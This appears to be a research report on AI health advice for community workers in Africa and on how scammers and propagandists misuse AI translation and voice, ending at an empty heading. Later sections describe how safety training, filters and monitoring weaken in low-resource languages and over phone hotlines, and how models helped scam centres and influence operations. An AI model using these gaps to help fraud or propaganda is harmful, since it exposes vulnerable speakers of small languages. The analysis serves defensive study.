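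The workers spoke their questions, but the models received only transcripts, all of which linguists had checked against the recordings and corrected. The workers had also had a day's training in giving complete details and recording somewhere quiet, and the nurses still rejected more than a fifth of the recordings, for example because they were inaudible or left out something a clinician would need. A live hotline would also receive questions like the rejected ones.

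Translation was less of a problem. Linguists left about 96% of GPT-4o's English translations of the corrected transcripts unchanged, compared with 21% for a specialised Kinyarwanda tool.

Nobody used these answers to treat a patient. The follow-up study will not change patients' care either, because it is a "silent" trial, according to *New study examines how generative AI can assist community health workers* (2025) by PATH, the nonprofit that coordinates much of this research. Rwanda's workers already have a phone app with a fixed decision tree, which can handle unusual symptoms badly, according to Menon and colleagues' *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (2025). That app is a fairer baseline for a chatbot than no help at all.

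### What health workers do with the advice

A chatbot's good answer helps the patient only if the health worker uses it well. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tested this with 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, in northern Nigeria. Each patient first saw one of 21 health workers, who typed up a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. A language model commented on the plan in English, and the worker revised it. A doctor then examined the patient from scratch and provided the actual treatment. Afterwards the doctor rated the worker's two plans without knowing which was revised.

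The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their tests for 33%. After 95% of consultations they said the model had helped them provide better care. The doctors saw much less improvement. These are their ratings for 450 patients:

| Problem in the worker's plan | Original plan | Change after feedback (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis is missing | 42.6% | 0.0 |
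| A diagnosis is wrong or unnecessary | 18.6% | +0.2 |
| A medicine is missing | 38.3% | −2.5 |
| A medicine is wrong or unnecessary | 20.8% | +0.4 |
| Care instructions are missing | 41.1% | −2.2 |
| Any error | 64.2% | −0.9 |

Only the two reductions of more than two points are statistically significant. Both are small, given how many plans still had something missing.

To find out why, Abaluck and colleagues had another model, GPT-5, sort the feedback by whether it would bring the worker's plan closer to the doctor's. The first model suggested about 376 changes per 100 patients. Of these, 198 would have brought the plan closer, 132 would have moved it further away, and the rest were unclear. The workers ignored most suggestions of both kinds, following 37% of those that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

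In one case, the model's advice to the worker was to start treatment only after a positive malaria test. The worker deleted the test from the plan and kept the malaria drug.

Some of the problem comes from the workers' notes. When the researchers gave the model the doctor's description of the symptoms and examination instead of the worker's, its suggestions about tests improved, but it still made more than one suggestion per patient that departed from the doctor's plan. A model might do better if it asked the worker for details missing from the notes before giving advice.

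The doctors are an imperfect standard, though, because a plan can match theirs and still miss an illness. The researchers tested patients with relevant symptoms for anaemia, and 49 had it. The health workers had ordered the test for 4 of them before the model's feedback and 5 after it, and the doctors had ordered it for only 4. The laboratory results don't show much benefit from the feedback either, because it led to 27 extra anaemia tests that found one case.

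Academic doctors who read the written records saw more benefit from the feedback. They reviewed 59 cases, mostly ones where the clinic doctor had considered the original plan harmful or seen a big difference between the two plans. They judged that the feedback cut the share of plans with an error by 16 points, from 63%. The clinic doctors saw a drop of about 4 points in the same cases, which could be chance. The two groups disagreed mostly about patients with high blood pressure. The academic doctors may have better understood the long-term danger, or the clinic doctors, having met the patients, may have doubted that they would keep taking the tablets.

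### Whether patients recover

Only the Kenyan trial followed patients after they went home. Between April and July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics run by the company Penda Health in and around Nairobi. They randomly chose 52 of 103 clinical officers to work with AI Consult, a program that uses GPT-4o to review the officer's typed notes during the visit. It shows a green light for no concerns, yellow for a minor concern and red for a serious one.

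An expert panel reviewed 2,000 records and found that officers with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis, and about the same increase for an appropriate treatment plan. Researchers phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days to ask whether treatment had failed, for instance because the patient had to return with the same symptoms or had a dangerous reaction. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officers had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officers did not.

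After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the tool cut the odds of failure by 23% (95% interval: a 45% cut to an 8% rise). In the raw counts, the AI group did slightly worse. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others, so differences in how sick each clinic's patients were could distort the raw comparison. The adjustment is sensible, but an estimate that changes direction because of it is weak evidence of a benefit.

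The result isn't a reason to dismiss the tool. The best estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to 1 more. GPT-4o cost about 4 cents per patient, so at the best estimate, preventing a failure would cost about $8, not counting software and staff. Patients of officers with the tool also spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics, though this comes from an unplanned analysis. The clinics already audited their officers' work, which left less to improve than at a rural public clinic. GPT-4o is also well behind current models.

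### Why better notes may not mean healthier patients

Before the trial, the evidence for AI Consult looked stronger. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues studied an almost identical version at the same clinics in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) and calculated that it would prevent diagnostic errors in 22,000 visits a year and treatment errors in 29,000. Every clinician they surveyed said the tool had improved their care. The University of Birmingham, whose researchers worked on the later trial, announced the trial under the headline *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The headline is accurate, but readers could easily take it to mean that patients got better faster.

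A health worker can be satisfied with advice that doesn't help the patient. She judges it by whether it sounds sensible and makes her feel less alone, and she rarely finds out whether the diagnosis was right. The form for reporting mistakes also affects how many get reported. In Kano, when workers had to write an explanation to report a model error, they did so after only 0.5% of consultations, but 10 of the 18 who answered the question in a final survey said the model had made errors.

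Clinical notes can improve more than care does. The Kenyan software let officers copy the model's suggestions into the record, so a grader who reads a more complete note may partly be grading GPT-4o. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a Nigerian study, found that reviewers rated workers' answers as more accurate, empathetic and trustworthy when the workers used ChatGPT, but those ratings don't measure what happened to anyone who followed the answers.

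Most patients also recover whatever the clinician writes. Suppose a tool corrects the treatment of 100 patients in every 1,000, that 2% of those 100 would otherwise have had a treatment failure, and that the correction prevents half of these failures. The tool then prevents one failure per 1,000 patients. A trial would need roughly 300,000 patients in each group to detect that reliably, and the Kenyan trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen of PATH, one of the researchers, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to find a meaningful difference (Michigan Public, *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, 2026).

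A few patients may gain a great deal. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert flagged his fast heart rate, so she listened to his heart, heard a murmur and sent him to a specialist, who diagnosed a heart defect. Benefits like this are too rare to show up in an average, and some would appear long after 14 days. Treating high blood pressure likewise prevents strokes years later.

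### Which studies tested voice or a local language

These results say little about the two features that open chatbots to people who cannot read or don't speak a major language.

| Study | How the worker asked | Language the model used | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | By voice, but people corrected the transcripts | English, and Kinyarwanda for 105 graded questions | Doctors' scores for the answers |
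| Kano clinics | Typed notes | English | Doctors' ratings and laboratory tests |
| Kenyan clinics | Typed notes, which the software read automatically | Presumably English | Treatment failure within 14 days |
| CHEWA hotline, Nigeria | Phone call | Not announced | Expert review of the answers; no results yet |

Only Rutunda and colleagues compared English with a local language, and they measured the quality of written answers. The Kano and Kenyan results show how typed advice affects trained staff. A company that cites those results in support of a Hausa voice service would be attributing the effect of typed advice to voice or language.

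A trial of CHEWA (Community Health Extension Worker Assistant), a free hotline that workers can call from a basic phone, should provide more evidence about voice. According to PATH's *New trial in Nigeria evaluates voice-based hotline* (2025), 100 health workers in Kano and Oyo states were to use the line from 26 June 2025 until they had logged about 3,000 patients. Medical experts read the transcripts on the same day, and if an answer could do harm, one of them phones the worker and helps to reach the patient. The announcement doesn't give the language of the calls. Many patients in Kano speak Hausa and many in Oyo speak Yoruba, but the workers train in English, so the calls may be in English, with the workers translating for patients.

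PATH does not appear to have published any results for CHEWA. Its programme web page, *Large language models for health equity*, lists only a study protocol and the launch announcement. The trial should eventually show how often the answers are safe and whether workers keep calling. With about 30 patients per worker and no mention of a group without the hotline, it is unlikely to show whether patients recover better. According to PATH's *CHEWA* (2025), a summary of the protocol, a 2010 study in southern Nigeria found that health extension workers had good results when they could phone a doctor. The trial still has to establish whether a language model can stand in for that doctor.

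### Asking through a helper or asking directly

A helper's greatest advantage may be that she can examine the patient. Njeri's alert was useful because she had a stethoscope and knew what to listen for, whereas a parent with the same alert could not have checked it. A helper can also adapt the advice, for example by choosing a drug that the clinic has in stock or explaining a dose in spoonfuls.

The health worker seems to be less reliable at catching the model's errors. The Kano workers followed bad suggestions nearly as often as good ones, even though their study training had warned them that the feedback could be flawed. In Kenya, the more common problem was that officers ignored good advice. The expert panel rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but officers followed the advice in full only 19.5% of the time. The panel judged their decision unjustified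 in 72% of cases. Better training might help with both problems. Showing workers fewer, more important suggestions might help more, since they have little time to weigh four suggestions per patient when others are waiting.

The chatbot also adds less when a trained person is already there, because a patient at a clinic could otherwise rely on the clinician's own judgement. Suppose, using invented numbers on the scale from the earlier worked example, that 40% of non-readers can see a helper when they need to, the advice is right 85% of the time and worth 20 more than the helper's unaided advice, and 3% of answers do harm worth 200. The average gain per non-reader is 0.4 × (17 − 6) = 4.4. The non-reader who asked a hotline directly gained 8 if a quarter of the wrong answers did harm, and would gain 4 if half of them did. Whether non-readers gain more from a helper or a hotline thus depends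 on how often a wrong answer hurts someone, which researchers have barely measured for direct users.

Reach also depends on how near the helper is. Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers, roughly one for every 230 people, so a villager there may be able to ask a neighbour. Where the helper works at a clinic, as in the Kano and Kenyan studies, a patient may have to travel and wait.

Even where there are enough workers, they ask fewer questions than patients would. Penda's first version of the tool waited for clinicians to ask for a second opinion, and OpenAI reports that this version had limited results. The later version reads every note, so it can also catch a mistake that the clinician doesn't suspect. Like the first version, a hotline such as CHEWA relies on the worker to notice that she needs help and call, and Njeri says her team may see five or six patients an hour.

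Patients ask many questions when they can ask for themselves. Jacaranda Health, which supports pregnant women at Kenyan public clinics, began by texting appointment reminders, and mothers replied with questions about swelling, headaches and avocados. The service received fewer than 100 questions a day at first and now receives 15,000, according to NPR's *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). At three minutes each, answering them all would take about 94 nurses working eight-hour days. Few women would walk to a clinic to ask about avocados, and some with a serious symptom don't know it is serious until someone tells them.

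Asking a chatbot directly is usually more private than asking through a health worker. A village health worker may be the patient's neighbour or her husband's cousin, and some are uncomfortable talking about sex. A woman who wants to ask about contraception or a beating may prefer a chatbot. But if she shares a phone, other people can find out what she asked more easily than if she had talked to someone at the clinic.

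Having experts check a chatbot's answers costs far more than generating them. Rutunda and colleagues calculate that if each Rwandan community health worker asked one question every working day, expert checking would cost more than $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what they paid their graders. At their prices, the model would generate the same answers in Kinyarwanda for about $66,000. A health ministry is unlikely to pay for checking every answer, so it has to decide which ones a person checks.

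Jacaranda combines the two routes. Mothers write in directly, and software sorts their questions and flags those that may need urgent care. Women can ask small questions freely, and nurses can save their time for the dangerous ones. But if a mother's message sounds routine and the software misses the warning sign, nobody who could examine her will know that she wrote.

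## What translation and voice add for fraudsters, propagandists and attackers

The software that lets a Rwandan mother ask about a fever in Kinyarwanda also lets a fraudster in Cambodia write to her in that language. Language help can aid harm by letting people reach victims or audiences whose language they don't speak, or by letting them learn something dangerous in a language they understand well. The swindler in the earlier worked example gained most when he knew nobody who spoke his victims' language.

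Most of the evidence comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe accounts they have banned. The companies can see what these users typed, but usually not what happened afterwards. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, presents the most notable cases rather than typical ones. Anthropic also loses sight of a propaganda operation once it goes live. For fraud, OpenAI relies largely on what scammers told ChatGPT about their earnings. Neither company can see people who run models on their own computers. The cases therefore show what people have tried, but are a poor guide to how often it happens or how well it works.

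### Fraud in the victim's language

Chinese speakers, probably in Cambodia, sent the Kinyarwanda messages, according to OpenAI's *Operation “Wrong Number”* (2025). They offered people high pay for trivial work, such as liking videos on TikTok, and later asked for a deposit or a fee to unlock larger rewards. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate targets' messages into Chinese and their own replies into the target's language, which could be English, Spanish, German, Swahili, Kinyarwanda or Haitian Creole.

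The scammers made absurd offers of more than $5 for a single like, which some sellers provide for less than a cent, so the fraud hardly depended on subtle writing. It did require holding a conversation, which translation made possible. Some recruits demanded refunds, so at least a few had paid, but OpenAI could not tell how many people the group reached.

Other scam centres use chatbots in much the same way. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes networks in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria that mostly asked for simple help such as translation. One Cambodian group ran WhatsApp chats in which half a dozen invented investors talked with an invented expert. The operators translated the whole conversation from Chinese in one block.

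Translation also helps scammers communicate with one another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating service for Indonesian men, also very likely run from Cambodia. The centre already employed Indonesian speakers, and ChatGPT translated between them and their Chinese-speaking supervisors. An automated receptionist greeted men who clicked on an advertisement, and staff then pressed them for larger and larger payments. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, about $1,200 (OpenAI gives $12,000, which seems to have an extra zero). The scammers' messages suggest they dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

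Another group posed as American law firms that could recover money for fraud victims. It, too, used ChatGPT mostly to translate private messages, and sometimes asked for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. The chatbot may have added more than a hired translator would, since a bilingual accomplice with no legal background might have managed that tone less well. The FBI has warned the public about the scheme, which it says targets vulnerable people, particularly the elderly.

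AI translation has not yet replaced people who speak the victims' language. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) finds that it has made it easier for South-East Asian scam centres to reach new audiences, but recruiters still advertise for speakers of German, Polish, Dutch, Swedish and Norwegian, among others, according to the newspaper Tabla. *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*, by the investigative journalism network OCCRP, adds that investigators have identified people from at least 80 countries in the region's scam compounds, some of whom had been trafficked. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an operation around the Cambodian city of Poipet, where staff used ChatGPT to translate for targets and for one another. Some of their conversations mentioned debts, detention and attempts to escape.

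Live calls are probably one reason recruiters still want fluent speakers. Anthropic describes a Chinese company that ran more than 20 dating apps for American users. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people, who exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users in two weeks. Writing that many messages would take about 350 people, each sending one a minute for eight hours a day. The company still paid real people to appear on video calls and follow users on social media, and when they typed, another model suggested three replies to choose from. Users bought coins to keep chatting, but Anthropic doesn't report how much they lost.

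INTERPOL (2026) estimates that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods. That figure covers every use of AI, so translation's contribution is unknown. It may also partly reflect which gangs adopt AI, since larger, better-organised ones probably do so earlier and would earn more anyway. Total fraud losses are uncertain too, and Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion* repeats INTERPOL's warning that many victims never report theirs.

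### Job applicants and lone scammers with weak English

North Korea places agents in remote jobs at foreign companies to earn money for the state and steal data. It used to spend years training them. Anthropic says in Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025) that AI has removed that need, and that people who cannot write basic code or communicate professionally in English now pass technical interviews. The news article *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat* adds that once hired, they use Claude mostly to keep the job.

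Passing an interview is a clearer result than most threat reports contain, but it doesn't show how much the language help mattered on its own, because the same applicants also needed help with the code to pass. North Korea can probably send more applicants as a result, since it can now use people it would previously have had to train or reject.

The same article describes a bot on the messaging app Telegram that helped people with limited English write warm, flattering messages to romance-scam targets in the United States, Japan and South Korea. It had more than 10,000 monthly users. Its customers don't need the supervisors, compound or staff that the Cambodian centres do, so the bot gives a lone scammer some of what an organised group already has. The number of users is a poor guide to the number of victims, and some users may have paid for the bot once and given up.

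### What small languages used to keep out

Clumsy writing used to give many frauds away, as INTERPOL officials noted in The Star's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026). The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) lists poor grammar and missing cultural context among the signs that language models can largely remove. It describes an Iranian state-backed group that used Gemini to translate into and out of local languages and to explain unfamiliar phrases. Google expects AI-assisted messages to fool more people, which is plausible, but the report doesn't compare success rates with and without AI.

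Speakers of smaller languages had extra protection because few foreign fraudsters could write to them. How much protection they had depended on the size of the language. Suppose one in every 1,000 people contacted loses $200, so a scam centre makes an average of 20 cents per person contacted. If hiring a speaker costs $12,000 a year and translation software costs $600, the centre must contact 60,000 people a year to cover the cost of the speaker, but only 3,000 to cover the cost of the software.

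| People the scam can reach in a year | Takings | Profit with a hired speaker | Profit with translation software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $188,000 | $199,400 |
| 60,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $11,400 |
| 20,000 | $4,000 | −$8,000 | $3,400 |
| 3,000 | $600 | −$11,400 | $0 |

The software adds little for the largest group. Its effect is greatest for languages with about 3,000 to 60,000 reachable people, which were too few to justify paying a salary. Based on counts by van Esch and colleagues, about 800 languages have between 10,000 and 100,000 speakers. If victims are poorer and lose $20 instead of $200, both thresholds rise tenfold, so poverty still protects some communities.

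The documented cases don't yet involve languages that small. Swahili, Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole each have millions of speakers, and the UNODC's list of recruitment languages is entirely European. Fraudsters still mainly target places with more money. Stimson Center's *The Accountability Gap* describes their approach as "scattergun", putting scale ahead of precision and targeting the general population whatever its language. When adding a language costs almost nothing, that approach could spread to every language the software handles well enough.

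Scammers can make do with mediocre translation because they lose little when a message is clumsy. Chatbots probably already handle Kinyarwanda well enough for them, judging by how well GPT-4o translated Rwandan health workers' questions into English, although translating into Kinyarwanda may be harder. The language barrier probably still protects Fulani speakers more for now, especially on the phone. Honest services may weaken this protection, because people learn to distrust awkward language only if genuine messages are well written, and honest chatbots often sound awkward in Kinyarwanda and Swahili too. A farmer who gets used to good advice in an odd voice has less reason to hang up on a fraudster who sounds the same.

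The clearest example of someone using AI to get past this kind of protection comes from Anthropic, which describes an operator aligned with the Chinese government who spoke no Arabic but wanted informants in Syria to report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. Over several days, Claude wrote messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they arrived and played an Arabic-speaking expert who checked whether the deception was convincing. Formal textbook Arabic would have marked the operator as an outsider, and a native speaker with the right background would have been hard to recruit for such work. Claude refused some requests, including one for help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

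Chatbots also help people recognise fraud. OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. But this compares numbers of uses, and one scammer's request can produce a message for thousands of people. Checking a message also requires a smartphone, data and enough reading ability to paste in a text. Someone who receives her first fluent scam message in Haitian Creole may have no such help, and a chatbot may also be less likely to refuse a scammer's request in that language.

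### Synthetic voices and recorded ones

Audio can fool people who cannot read a text scam or a fake news website. One operator in Gaibandha, a district in Bangladesh, wrote a program that had Claude produce fake Bengali news in favour of the Awami League, the party that lost power in 2024. Each run generated 15 headlines and three full stories, which other software turned into audio and video for Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. He aimed the stories at rural supporters with limited literacy, and his notes describe them as simple enough that "even village people understand". He worked in a local language, so he gained nothing from translation. With AI he produced at least 300 false stories, far more than he could easily have written himself, and by using speech he reached people who would have missed a written article.

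Anthropic found matching videos on several channels but no sign that they spread further. This finding may understate their effect in a village, where a whole family can watch a video on one phone and a company can't track what people pass on by word of mouth.

Voice cloning imitates a particular person and exploits listeners' trust in them. In the May edition of its tracker, Google Threat Intelligence Group describes pro-Russian videos that probably used cloned voices of real journalists over altered footage. Anthropic reports that an Iranian operator cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared stories in advance for the Supreme Leader's succession. Neither company measured whether listeners believed the voices.

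There is less evidence of cloned voices in fraud than headlines suggest. *Deepfakes, voice cloning and weaponised AI*, a UN News feature (Gil, 2026), presents cloning as part of a worldwide rise in organised fraud. But the companies' threat reports contain few cases, probably because criminals clone voices with other software and so don't appear in the records of ChatGPT or Claude. Cloning is likely to work best in languages with good speech synthesis, because a caller who claims to be a nephew in trouble has to sound like him, and a foreign accent would expose the fraud.

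Speaking to a service, unlike typing, also exposes people to being identified by their voice. Anthropic describes a consultant, probably based in Bamako, who used Claude to build a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers roughly 25 million SIM cards, captures calls and can recognise a speaker who changes SIM. Anthropic banned his account, but the ban did not stop the platform, which runs on local computers with its own models. The Zambian callers who felt safe because nobody could link their number to a question would have less reason to where the government records calls and recognises voices.

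### Propaganda in more languages

States and political groups have used chatbots to translate propaganda and make it sound local. Anthropic and OpenAI rate how far an operation spread on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (material confined to one community on one platform) to 6.

| Who ran it | What language help added | Where it appeared | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian speaker in the Central African Republic | Scripts and posts that read like a local journalist's | Local radio, Telegram, news outlets | 4 |
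| French advertising agency | Articles in about 20 languages | About 70 fake news sites and linked accounts | 2 |
| Three Iranian state bodies | Material in six languages, including Urdu and Malay | Iranian messaging apps and social media | 3 |
| Operator in Bangladesh | Fake news in Bengali for audio and video | Facebook, YouTube, TikTok | 3 |
| Network defending an alleged Russian cult leader | Russian articles in Argentine Spanish | Fake news pages, some regional news sites | Low 4 |
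| Account probably based in Russia | English articles under an invented academic's name | African news websites | Low 4 |

The number of languages doesn't predict the rating. The French agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, and hardly anyone responded. The operation in the Central African Republic had a radio station, Lengo Songo, which the Russian mercenary group Wagner had founded and funded in 2017. Like callers to a voice hotline, its listeners don't need to read or have internet access. Claude helped one Russian speaker prepare its material in a local style, but Wagner had built the station's audience years earlier.

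OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from studying a Russian content farm. Some of the farm's AI-written posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none, and the posting account's popularity seemed to matter more than the text. The Argentine network's own Facebook posts got fewer than ten reactions each. The network got its higher rating because regional news sites published its articles.

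Cheap translation therefore helps most when people already have a channel, such as a state broadcaster, a popular account or an editor who will print a stranger's article. Small local newsrooms may be especially vulnerable because they have few staff to check who wrote a free article in good local Spanish. The scale measures where material appeared, so an operation could reach a 4 without changing anyone's mind.

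In its February and May reports, Google said it had found no sign that AI had given propagandists a breakthrough. It described only ordinary productivity gains in research, writing and adapting material for local audiences. This fits the low engagement in most of the cases in the table. But Google could report only what it could see, and its investigators had found no evidence that the articles people wrote with Gemini were circulating.

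### Learning something dangerous in one's own language

Many people worry that chatbots will give dangerous technical skills to those who previously lacked the money or education to acquire them. Chatbots that work in local languages might increase this risk by explaining difficult material to people who can't read it in English.

The threat reports contain a few examples of people getting technical help in their own language. An Iranian group used Claude in Persian to work on malicious software. Users in China who described themselves as novice programmers asked ChatGPT, in Chinese, how to install software that swaps faces in live video, and ChatGPT answered from the software's public instructions. Both sets of users were probably state-linked or at least organised, and wrote in languages with plentiful text. None of the cases involves someone who speaks only a low-resource language learning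 to do something dangerous.

People with few resources have gained more in hacking. Anthropic describes an activist who, using stolen access to AI models, broke into at least 14 of 42 organisations and built a searchable database of private information. It judges that such a campaign would have needed many skilled operators a year earlier. AI agents carried out much of the work in these attacks, so attackers have less to learn. Language also matters less because they only have to describe what they want, though they still have to choose the target and judge the result.

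Weapons are harder to build with a chatbot's help. Anthropic found a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. The group already had the hardware and relevant expertise, and its one known test appears to have failed. The five biological cases in the same report all involved working scientists, most connected to state research, and Anthropic does not claim they meant harm. They used Claude to plan, analyse and write up research they were already equipped to do.

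The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off. Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete tasks that model steps in making a virus.

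| Result | With language models (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but the models may still have helped. People who had them got further through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that they were 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one (range 0.74 to 2.62). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (range 0.69 to 2.35). Since 6.6% of the internet group completed those tasks, that implies a completion rate of about 9% with the models, though anywhere from 5% to 15% is plausible.

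The trial was too small to settle the matter, mainly because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the other group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they actually saw, they calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

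The participants also differed greatly from the people whom local-language services are meant to reach. All of them lived around Boston, 81% were undergraduates, and half studied a biology-related subject. Hong and colleagues required them to know enough English to follow written protocols, and everyone took a four-hour course in using language models. The trial also supplied a fully equipped laboratory and its materials, so it tested whether a chatbot helps an educated English speaker who already has everything else. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

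The earlier studies that Hong and colleagues review don't fill this gap either. Most of the publicly available ones tested planning on paper or finding information, and the few with hands-on work were short or had at most ten participants. Hong and colleagues point to no study that used speech, a low-resource language or people who read poorly, so the uplift for someone in that position is unknown. It could be larger than in Boston, because they start with almost no usable material. It could also be smaller, because the models often gave participants in Boston wrong answers on the hardest tasks, and someone who can't check a reply against a manual would catch fewer of them.

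Participants got GPT-5 only in the last weeks of the trial, which ended in August 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic says its 2025 models were well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology. It says it can no longer give this assurance for its current models, so it restricts many biological questions on the strongest of them. Better models would make fewer of the mistakes that held the Boston group back, and they translate better into smaller languages, but they can't supply a laboratory. Spoken guidance might help a little at the bench, where a person's hands are busy, but the popularity of YouTube suggests beginners needed to see the work done.

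The same help with language can therefore benefit an organised group much more than a lone novice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that translation raises the chance that each can understand what they need, or make themselves understood, from 10% to 80%. Suppose also that a scam centre has a 90% chance of having everything else it needs, including phones, payment accounts and staff, while a novice who wants to make a biological weapon has a 1% chance of having the laboratory, materials and skill.

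| | Success without translation | Success with translation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scam centre | 9% | 72% | 63 percentage points |
| Lone novice | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.7 percentage points |

The novice and the scam centre both become eight times as likely to succeed, but the scam centre's chance rises by 90 times as many percentage points. This fits the reported cases, in which almost everyone who benefited from translation already had an organisation, money or an audience. The novice could still matter more if his success would do over 90 times as much harm, as a biological attack easily could. How much to worry about him therefore depends mostly on the 1%, which no trial has measured, because Hong and colleagues gave their participants the laboratory. A hacker is closer to the scam centre, since he needs little beyond a computer and an internet connection.

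## Why safeguards weaken in other languages and in speech

Anthropic and OpenAI caught the scam centres and propagandists by monitoring account activity. This monitoring is the last of three layers of safeguards, after safety training and filters. All three can work less well in other languages when developers build them mainly on English.

In safety training, developers show a model many harmful requests paired with suitable refusals, or reward it for responses that people or other models prefer, until it refuses similar requests. Most of the examples are in English, so the model will refuse a harmful request in Hausa only if what it learned in English carries over.

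Filters check the question before the model answers, the answer before the user gets it, or both. They are usually separate, smaller models that label text as safe or unsafe. A filter that understands Hausa poorly can let harmful requests through or block harmless ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that two recent filters cover 17 and 119 languages, according to their makers, but that much of the training data is machine-translated from English and independent tests are less reassuring.

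Monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations. Some warning signs, such as hundreds of near-identical messages a day, don't depend on the language, and OpenAI caught the group that wrote to Kinyarwanda speakers. Staff still need a good translation to judge what a conversation is about, and the threat reports can't show how many abusers the companies miss in each language. Researchers have paid more attention to the other two layers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, discusses training, filters and tests but not monitoring. Phone hotlines probably make monitoring harder, because all the callers' questions can reach the model company through the hotline's one account, and only the hotline can tell the callers apart.

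### Harmful requests that get useless answers

A model can fail to refuse a harmful request but cause no harm because its answer is too garbled to use. A test that counts only harmful answers passes the model in this case.

In *AfriGuard*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) built a test that separates the two. It covers ten African languages, including Hausa, Swahili and Twi, with about 250 realistic local situations for each. Each situation has two harmless and two harmful requests, and native speakers checked the labels and translations.

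Azime and colleagues first asked models to sort the requests into safe and unsafe. Nearly half of the specialised filters scored 53.1% or less on a measure that counts both missed harm and false alarms, where guessing would score about 50%. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harm, while the others tended to flag harmless requests. Adapting a model to the languages seems to matter more than its size. The filter ShieldGemma scored 53.1% with 9 billion parameters and lower with 27 billion, but a general 9-billion-parameter model adapted to African languages scored 90.6%.

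They then had ten models respond to the requests, and a model judge graded the responses for safety and for quality of language. These are some of the scores, out of 100:

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
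| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| AfriqueQwen3.5 4B | 50.6 | 70.0 | 39.7 | 68.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 36.0 | 78.0 | 16.4 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

The weaker models often failed to help with harmful requests because their answers were broken or off the point, with no sign that they had recognised the harm. This accidental protection should shrink as models get better at the language. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses 40 of 100 harmful requests, gives usable help with 20 and produces nonsense for the other 40. If its language improves and those 40 split between refusal and help in the same proportions as the rest, it will refuse 67 and help with 33. Harmful help rises by two-thirds, even though the model is no more likely to help when it responds coherently.

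Whether this happens depends on how much refusals improve along with the language. In the table they improve a lot, and GPT-5.6 Luna is nearly as safe in the African languages as in English. But the strongest models come from companies that can also afford the most safety training, so the table doesn't show that better language alone makes a model safer. The company that makes the top-scoring model also makes the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol. The two Qwen models are a closer comparison because AfriqueQwen is a version adapted to African languages. It does better than Qwen3.5 4B in those languages on both measures, but its safety score in English is eight points lower.

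### Recognising harm without refusing

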